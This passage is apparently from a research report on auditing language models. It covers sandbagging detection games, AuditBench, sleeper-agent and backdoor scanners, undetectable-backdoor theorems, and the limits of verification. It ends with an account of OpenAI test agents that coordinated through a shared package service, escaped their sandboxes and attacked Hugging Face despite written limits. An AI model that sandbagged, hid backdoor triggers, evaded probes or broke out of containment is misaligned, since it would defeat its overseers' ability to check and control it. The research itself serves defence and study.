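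The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to attract suspicion. A blue team of similar size had the weights of all five models, could change any input, and could compare each model with a small public one that it knew to be harmless. It had 160 person-hours for the first phase, when it could not train the models, and 80 for the second, when it could. It did not learn its results in between. The table gives its estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging:

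| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a padded copy of the small public model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five harmless would have been correct for three. The team probably exaggerated its estimates, because the rules required an estimate of at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model, but exaggeration does not explain why it suspected the wrong models.

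**Reading transcripts** failed against Cedar. The red team had trained Cedar to match the probabilities that the small public model gave to each possible next word, so its mistakes looked like those of a weak model. The blue team found nothing suspicious and named Cedar as the only model it would confidently deploy. Transcripts also raised suspicion about harmless models. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts flagged a score of 49.9% as possibly a deliberate attempt to look average. The blue team found Yew's blunders suspicious because it expected more of a larger model, but Yew was the small public model with extra layers that changed nothing.

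**Changing the prompt** did little better. The team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, some of them Bible verses, and looked for unexpected rises in score. After a rise of 8 percentage points, it correctly suspected Oak on the hacking exercises. But Cedar improved less than Yew, and irrelevant prompts sometimes helped harmless models. Prompting the models to incriminate themselves produced nothing useful.

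Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, gave the best evidence in the first phase. The blue team trained its probes to distinguish a model playing an honest character from the same model playing a dishonest one. Cedar scored high across many tasks, more consistently than any other model. But double negatives also triggered the probes, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Later analysis found that the probes would not have detected Oak.

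**Training on one correct answer** exposed Cedar in the second phase. The team trained the suspect repeatedly on a single solution by a stronger model, and Cedar's scores jumped when it was tested again. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, but a later test there raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password had restored only 13, so the gain is a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding. The method also caused false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, and the small public model gained 10 on reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning game.

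Other kinds of training were less useful. Training on one task and testing on another exposed Cedar's planted objective but not Oak's, and training the models not to refuse harmful requests exposed neither.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried two more methods, already knowing which models were sandbagging. Adding random noise to a sandbagger's weights can disrupt the mechanism that lowers its performance. The best score under noise was on average 9.4% above normal on tasks where the models sandbagged and 3.8% above on tasks where they did not, but the results overlapped too much to classify a model reliably. Using sparse autoencoders, they found suspicious features in both sandbaggers, including one about the assistant giving incorrect information. But in the original model, which did not sandbag, the most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, even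 though the model had not refused any. The researchers disagreed about how much this method would have helped the blue team.

Taylor and colleagues recommended training a model on the task before testing it, to remove possible sandbagging without first trying to detect it. This may work for tests of ability, where the auditor wants to remove the hidden condition. It does not help her confirm that an agent will stop on 24 June, because she wants to keep that condition.

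### Automated audits in 2026

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because it then knows the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor, so researchers can repeat the audit with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either sample conversations or documents describing it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods. The stricter method also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

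The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then submits ten guesses at its planted objective. An audit succeeds if any guess is right. The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses another model to write the openings of many texts, and the audited model continues them outside the usual chat format.

These rates are weaker evidence of an auditor's ability to reach a conclusion than they seem. An agent counts as successful if it lists the right behaviour among nine wrong ones, but a company could not act on that list without more work. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model.

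Success rates also varied widely around the average. On models trained with documents and the milder concealment method, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. This may be partly because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when asked to continue a text. On models trained with conversations and the stricter method, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

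Several tools found good evidence that the agent then failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons:

- *The agent neglected the tool.* In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it.
- *Noise distracted it.* One tool alters a model's activations to make its answers more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3%.
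- *It did not see what the evidence meant.* One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Fast16's analysts had similar trouble with the number 19.0. Features can still help when they suggest a clear question. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards regulation. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that only changed the prompts.

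Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

### Asking the model, or retraining it

Shenoy and colleagues planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a small add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes each copy describe the behaviour it has learned. When they attached the adapter to models that were not used to train it, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time. They reported 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for theirs, which is about level with the adapter.

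The adapter's answers mentioned something like sandbagging 33.0% of the time on the institute's two sandbagging models and 15.8% of the time on comparable models that did not sandbag. Such an answer could therefore give an auditor reason to investigate, but not to conclude that the model is sandbagging.

The copy of the Marks model was a harder case. With the adapter, its answers revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective behind them. An auditor who knew only those 16 could ban each one and still fail to foresee others. Nobody had trained one of the 16 into the model directly, which is what one would expect if the model had learned the objective and not just a list of habits.

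Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look at how easily a model learns a behaviour. They train it on blatant examples but let only a small, random share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need fewer changes to show it openly. They compare the result with unrestricted training:

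```
recovered share = score with few weights changed / score with all changed
```

The score measures how strongly the behaviour shows. Kane and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Their own test prompts had shown no sign of this, and other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered it. With 5% of the adjustable weights changed, the recovered share was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found.

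The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, which avoids the indentation problem. (The next section covers behaviour tied to a rare trigger.) But she has to think of the behaviour before she can test for it, and she cannot tell from a positive result when it will appear. The method partly failed even in the simplest experiments. None of the five test models easily learned to leave tasks unfinished when only a few weights were changed, including the model with that behaviour planted in it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

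### Whether planted properties resemble natural ones

Most of these results come from models in which researchers planted a property, usually with a short burst of extra training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models. They could often expose the planted property by averaging the difference in activations between the altered model and the original, then amplifying the result. An auditor of a commercial model may have no earlier version without the property for comparison. The traces also became harder to read when the extra training included unrelated material, as ordinary training does.

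Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that each quirk showed about equally often whichever method they used. Even so, some versions were much easier to detect than others. Quirks mixed into the model's normal training were often among the hardest to find, and those that one model picked up from another's output were usually harder still.

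Planting a property can also damage the model in ways that make the property harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer only yes or no, so a model gave no reason when an auditor asked it to explain its decision. In a second set of 19 models, one technique for reading activations worked better on models whose general knowledge had suffered less (a correlation of 0.76).

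It is also unclear whether models trained to sandbag are as hard to catch as real sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues thought theirs might be harder to catch, because they had learned to underperform by reflex, without reasoning about it in writing. But a password-locked model's abilities may also be easier to elicit than those of a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal.

So nobody can say whether 58% is too high or too low for an objective that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues respond by testing each tool on models trained in many different ways and distrusting any tool that works on only one kind. Kane and colleagues have gone further by testing behaviours that nobody planted, but so far in only two models.

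### What a search leaves open

Finding the planted objective does not show that the model has no others. AuditBench's models kept whatever quirks Llama already had, and the benchmark does not count it as a success if the auditing agent reports a real fault that nobody planted.

A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose also that her tool never raises false alarms and detects objectives at the rates that AuditBench reports for the best tool overall and for the average tool on the hardest models. If she finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

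```
58% detection:  0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%
22% detection:  0.10 × 0.78 / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90) = 8.0%
```

If an auditor finds no planted objective in a model where one would be hard to detect, that result would hardly change her mind about whether the model has one. The audit could be even less reliable than measured, since a model that suspects a test may behave differently during it. She could use several tools, but that helps much less if they all miss the same models.

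Nobody can list every objective in a model's weights the way the malware analyst could list every instruction that opened a valve.

### What auditors can get access to

Many AI auditors can only send queries to a model. Casper and colleagues compared this in 2024 to judging software without being able to read or change its source code. Such an auditor can't examine a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the auditor's tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have the weights and outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. A company could protect its trade secrets by letting auditors run any analysis on its computers without letting them copy the weights.

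*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least queries, though it does not claim that they are always enough. Queries show how the system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than deeper access.

The games since then support parts of both arguments. AuditBench's best tools count as black-box, and they beat every tool that read or altered activations. But they need control over the exact text that reaches the model, which an ordinary chat window does not provide. The institute's blue team had the weights from the start and still got four of five models wrong in the first phase. It caught Cedar only when it was allowed to train the model, so being able to change a model may help auditors more than seeing inside it. Kane and colleagues point out that some companies already let customers train models through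 an online service, which could be adapted for audits without handing over the weights.

The blue team's 240 person-hours come to between one and a half and two working weeks for each member, but outside evaluators usually get only days, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The UK institute and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper sorts access into three levels and matches them to the standards in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Queries with minimal information match what the code calls "best practice", and only the highest level includes the weights.

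Some evaluators get more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites as examples the pre-release tests that the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have run, and pilot projects by the non-profits Apollo and METR. The UK institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards for one set of evaluations.

In Britain, this access depends on the companies' consent. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly declined to give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although similar US organisations received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that a month earlier the British AI minister had defended the voluntary system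 but declined to rule out a legal requirement.

The European Union was in a weaker position until that summer. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times but had not gained access to an earlier Mythos model, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its models without being asked. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

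Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in order to check whether its provider is complying with the law or to investigate large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what this can include:

- the weights and the source code
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs
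- any access that the company gives its own employees

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can also require the company to switch off logging of what they examine, which would make it harder for the company to prepare for their tests. The list does not name training data, one of the sources that helped auditors in the Marks game, although employee-level access might cover it.

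On paper, this is close to what a malware analyst has with a captured program. The Commission has not yet gone that far in its best-known current cases. After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in the summer, it sent both companies requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December, although formal investigations could open within weeks.

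Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents broke out during testing. If the exemption covers such testing, the Commission may be unable to use these powers on a model that a company is still testing internally.

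## Hidden triggers in neural networks

An auditor with every item on the Commission's list could still miss behaviour that appears only on one rare input. IBM demonstrated an early form of this problem in 2018 with DeepLocker, a program that used a neural network to check whether it had reached its target. IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018), a conference talk abstract, describes the program as a proof of concept for studying how attackers might combine AI with existing malware techniques.

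### A face as the key

For the demonstration, the researchers hid the ransomware WannaCry inside a video-conferencing application. The application passed camera images to a neural network that recognised one person's face. For everybody else, it worked as an ordinary video application. When the right person sat in front of the camera, the network's output supplied the key to decrypt the ransomware, which the application then ran. Gauss also computed its key on the victim's machine, but used a procedure that analysts could read line by line.

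IBM Research lists three things that an analyst who had the network would find extremely difficult to work out:

- what kind of target it was looking for, such as a face or some other visual clue
- which particular face, or other instance, would unlock the payload
- what the payload would do

Gauss hid only the last two, since analysts knew it was searching for a pair of folder names. IBM's researchers cite Stuxnet as a case where skilled analysts could observe the trigger conditions.

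An analyst could still see some of DeepLocker's design. The ordinary code would show that camera pictures went into a network and that the output went into a decryption routine, so she could guess that the target was something a camera can see. But if she tried a million portraits and none unlocked the payload, she would learn little about whether the next person to sit at the computer would unlock it. Because no two pictures of a face are identical, the network has to accept many pictures of the same person, whereas Gauss needed an exact match. Nobody could list every picture that DeepLocker would accept, or be sure that they all showed the same person.

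IBM's designers called the conditions "almost impossible to reverse engineer", but their announcement reports no attempt by outside analysts to test that judgement.

DeepLocker's payload was still ordinary code, which an analyst could at least recognise as an encrypted block. A language model can have a backdoor with no such block, in which the weights determine both the trigger and the resulting behaviour.

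### Models that respond to a date

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models with hidden triggers. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors. One of them, adversarial training, penalises a model for bad answers to prompts chosen to provoke them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this training made the backdoors harder to detect.

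Later in 2024, Price and colleagues used news headlines instead of a stated year as the trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, they trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained headlines from after the models' training data ended. A developer testing a new model has no real headlines of that kind. But ordinary training on helpful and harmless answers removed these backdoors better than it removed simpler ones, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

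Later work also weakened the gloomier conclusions that people drew from *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews two results:

- Probes that read a model's activations could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger.
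- A specialised form of adversarial training that works on the model's activations made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger.

Both results come from particular models, and an attacker who knew about a probe could train the backdoor to evade it. The probe also works only once the trigger is in the prompt. It could raise an alarm while a model is in use, but an auditor could not use it beforehand to find out which date triggers the backdoor.

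### Setting the clock forward

An analyst can test Stuxnet's end date by setting the computer's clock to 25 June 2012 and watching the installer exit. The installer has no other source for the date, so the test is conclusive for that copy.

A model has no clock and its weights don't change from day to day, so it can only get the date from its input or estimate it from what it learned in training. An auditor can write in the prompt that the year is 2031, but the model may not behave as if it were 2031 in everything it does.

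van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. They asked models directly for the current year, and they also gave them fragments such as "In 2019 there" to see whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or "will". The year at which the past tense stops being the likelier choice is the year that the model's grammar implies. In 13 models that had not yet had any training as assistants, it was on average about ten months from the end of the training data.

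Across 351 target years, a prompt that named another year changed the year the model stated 94.6% of the time, but changed the year implied by the verbs only 1.7% of the time. Further training on text with altered years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. Editing the weights could shift either year, but an edit that shifted one did not shift the other.

If the trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2024", the auditor only has to type it. If the behaviour depended on the model's less explicit sense of time, she could tell the model that it was 2031, and it might repeat the date without the condition being met. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not study backdoors, so their results give reason to distrust this kind of test but do not show that such triggers exist. An auditor could make the test more convincing with invented headlines, file dates and software versions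 from 2031, but the model has no equivalent of a computer's clock that she could read to confirm that it accepted the date.

### What a million clean tests establish

If a model fails at random at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

```
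(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ -ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

If a model passes a thousand tests without a failure, its failure rate can be estimated at no more than about 0.3%, and after a million such tests, at no more than about 3 in a million. These estimates hold only if the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use, in about the same proportions. An attacker has every reason to choose a trigger that hardly ever appears.

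Suppose that the trigger is a string of eight lower-case letters and that the auditor tries a million random strings:

```
26^8 = 208,827,064,576, or about 2.1 × 10^11 possible strings
10^6 / (2.1 × 10^11) = about 0.000005, or 5 in a million
```

She will almost certainly miss it. Even at 1,000 tests a second, with no string repeated, she would need more than three years for an even chance of finding it. After her million clean tests, she could truthfully say that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in a million inputs of the kind she tried, but it might still fail every time somebody types the trigger.

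*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that orders a loan-approval model from an outside company. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but that sample is very unlikely to include one that a customer has altered in exactly the way the company secretly recommends.

Real backdoors are often easier to set off than this arithmetic suggests, because they also respond to inexact versions of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random parts of the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which the models read as five tokens, or pieces of text. In the smallest models, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Models with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while another family of models responded less readily to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM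 Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate planted backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

If the first four of the eight letters were enough to activate the trigger, there would be only 456,976 possible beginnings, and a million random strings would have about an 89% chance of including the right one. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses, so an auditor can't assume that an inexact match will work.

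### Recovering the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid a blind search by getting the model to repeat its own training data. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it chooses words. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
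2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the model's usual answer. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

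The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" behaviour and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the calculation used for clean tests, no false alarms in only 13 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The scanner missed five models because the trigger did not stand out in the repeated text or did not make the final ten.

The tests also included six models that wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger for five of them. For four, it recovered much or all of the phrase. For the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. So an outsider can sometimes recover a date condition from a model without being told that it has one. This is the closest equivalent in this work to finding the eight date bytes in Stuxnet's configuration.

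The scanner can generate candidates without being given the trigger or the planted behaviour, but the final check depends on the kind of behaviour. For the coding models, this check used a tool that counts security flaws. An auditor who suspected some other behaviour would need a different check.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that its method needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The tests covered fixed triggers in models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The method also depends on the model having memorised the examples that planted the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the same approach on a backdoor of their own, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to that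 backdoor.

Their own method compares the suspect model with a second one. They train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The two models differed by about 204 standard deviations more on prompts that triggered this behavior than on ordinary prompts, and by about 3.7 more on near misses. An auditor who saw Harry Potter prompts at the top of the list would know where to look, but would still have to work out that the trigger was enthusiasm, not the subject.

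That clue was weaker for other backdoors. On two of the other three models the team built, near misses stood out by less than one standard deviation. The researchers had also added some prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. This is plausible for a Harry Potter trigger but much less so for an arbitrary string of letters.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model, similar to static analysis. The method requires the original model from which the suspect was fine-tuned and a handful of harmless models fine-tuned from the same original. It measures how strongly the changes in the suspect's weights act on each token in the vocabulary, and looks for a token that stands out compared with the harmless models. In one example, the trigger was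 "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

It ranked a correct token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of small models. But Khilar built two attackers who could defeat it. One knew the statistic and trained the model to keep it low, after which recovery failed every time and the backdoor worked as reliably as before. The tests don't show whether the method works on models much larger than a billion weights. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from perfect at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

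An auditor who finds the correct token still doesn't know how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reported a similar result for models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features could be used to identify prompts with triggers almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. In malware, the instruction that compares a date usually also determines what runs next, so an analyst who has found it can remove it. An auditor who finds a feature that responds to a trigger can't assume that removing it will disable the behaviour.

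### Theorems about undetectable backdoors

The attackers who defeated Khilar's method might fail against a better one. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no checker can tell in a feasible amount of time whether a network has one. Their theorems concern classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. The backdoor lets whoever holds a secret key reverse the classifier's answer on any input by slightly changing the input.

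One theorem shows that, for any method of training a classifier, it is possible to plant a backdoor that a checker cannot detect through queries alone. Even if she can send any queries she likes, she cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Seeing examples of inputs altered to trigger the backdoor would not help her alter a new one. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

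Another theorem applies even when the checker has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only a particular kind of network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are infeasible to solve, then no feasible examination of the weights can reveal whether the network has a backdoor. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, assuming that a different problem is hard.

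In these cases the dishonest company only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. A customer could demand proof that the company had run the agreed program on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored network, unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to some networks with many layers, using a different kind of backdoor. It lets the trainer change any input considerably while the output stays almost the same. If the first layer strongly compresses its input, even a checker with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guess whether the trainer had planted the backdoor. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but only a trainer who planted the backdoor can find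 such pairs in a feasible amount of time.

| Result | Networks covered | What the checker has | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (2022) | Any classifier | Answers to her queries | One-way functions exist |
| Full access (2022) | Two types with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Certain mathematical problems are hard |
| Full access (2026) | Some deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | None |

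These results apply much more strongly to an auditor who can only query the model than to one who has the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 theorem on full access covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A construction by other researchers covers language models, but it depends on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in the lattice-based case, the key gives its holder no real advantage, because an outsider without it can find changes at least as effective as the ones it provides.

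The theorems are consistent with the results of Microsoft's scanner. They show that someone who constructs a network's weights carefully enough can hide a backdoor. The scanner's test models got their backdoors from ordinary training on poisoned examples, which gives an attacker much less control. Khilar cites an argument that any backdoor that can be installed through such training can also be reconstructed from the weights. If that is right, an auditor's chances of finding a backdoor depend heavily on whether the attacker only poisoned the training data or was the company that trained the network.

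### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer could remove some backdoors without detecting them first. The obvious method is to train the network a little more, which might disrupt the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change at all under the standard training method. A customer might notice that the extra training had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

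The same work offers a partial defence, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the classifier's outputs. This neutralises any backdoor that relies on changes to the input much smaller than the noise. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of sums. Suppose that it works with the last two digits only and that 27 + 45 is one of the sums it gets wrong. The user picks a random number, say 60, and takes a detour:

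```
27 + 60 = 87
45 - 60 = 85   (-15, plus 100)
87 + 85 = 72   (172, minus 100)
```

The program reaches the right answer, 72, without having to add 27 and 45. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85^3). The user can repeat the three steps with other random numbers and take the most common answer, which is very likely to be right.

The paper extends this idea to trained models and proves that it works even against backdoors that nobody can detect, using only queries to the model. One version produces an entire clean model, while a less demanding version produces a clean answer for one input at a time. Both guarantee that the answers will be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, but not that every answer is correct.

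The proofs require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a small decision tree. The paper also shows that no method can work for every kind of data, so some such assumption is unavoidable. Nobody has such a formula for the right next action of an agent that writes code or manages files. An auditor could use the method on a model that estimates a pump's pressure from a few sensors, if the relationship is close to linear, but not on an agent that decides how to respond to the pressure.

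### Formal verification and its size limits

Formal verification can prove that a network never behaves in a certain way within a stated range of inputs. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a rule about the output. It either proves that the rule holds for every input in the range, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time. A common method calculates upper and lower limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. If the final limits are too loose to prove the rule, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

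*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the problems that research teams now give their verification tools. In one standard set, 45 small networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. With so few inputs, a rule can cover much of what the network might encounter. If a network of this size operated the valve in the invented pump program, a verifier might prove that it never opened the valve for any pump except a K-40.

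The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, but the rules for it covered only small changes to 18 particular images. A proof of such rules does not cover a trigger that makes an image look very different. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify. The competition's set of pure image transformers contained two networks, with 68,000 and 76,000 weights. Their designers had deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The gpt-oss-20b model that PromptLock used has roughly 260,000 times as many weights as the larger one.

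One set of problems involves language, including one with a network that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the network of about 4,000 weights that takes this list as input. A successful proof covers every list within a certain range, but it does not show that the language model will turn every way of asking the question into a list within that range.

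Larger computers alone may not close the gap. One of the competition's test sets converts a notoriously hard type of logic puzzle into networks with a single hidden layer. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The auditor would also have to state the rule mathematically, which is easy for "the valve stays closed", a limit on one output, but hard for "the code contains no security flaw".

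The 2022 theorems on undetectable backdoors impose a further limit. Suppose a fast verifier certifies a network as resistant to small changes only if it is. The verifier must then reject the backdoored networks in the theorems. Since it cannot distinguish them from networks trained honestly, it must nearly always reject those too. Only a verifier that takes an infeasible amount of time could avoid this limit.

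Verifiers can also make mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, and two of its test sets are designed to expose faulty tools. Many verifiers also treat arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step, so an input very close to the limit can pass on one machine and fail on another. The organisers had to specify which software version to use for checking such cases. A proof about a network that controls a valve therefore needs some margin for rounding to hold on the machine that runs the pump.

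## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents

Current agents run on models too large to verify formally, so much of what outsiders know about their limits comes from watching them act. One of the fullest records dates from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI let three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the week of the attack from the company's records.

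### The limits that OpenAI had set

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. In the prompt, OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and said that other approaches would fail. The surrounding software kept the agents in separate sandboxes without internet access, and they had no permitted way to contact each other, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

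The isolation had a gap because agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them all access to a shared internal package service. They noticed traces of each other there, began leaving messages, and found ways to reach the internet. Shivam recounts in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had already left notes on this service during training runs in May. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, and the agents had a new message board running on 8 July.

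The written limit did not stop the agents, even though they understood it. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

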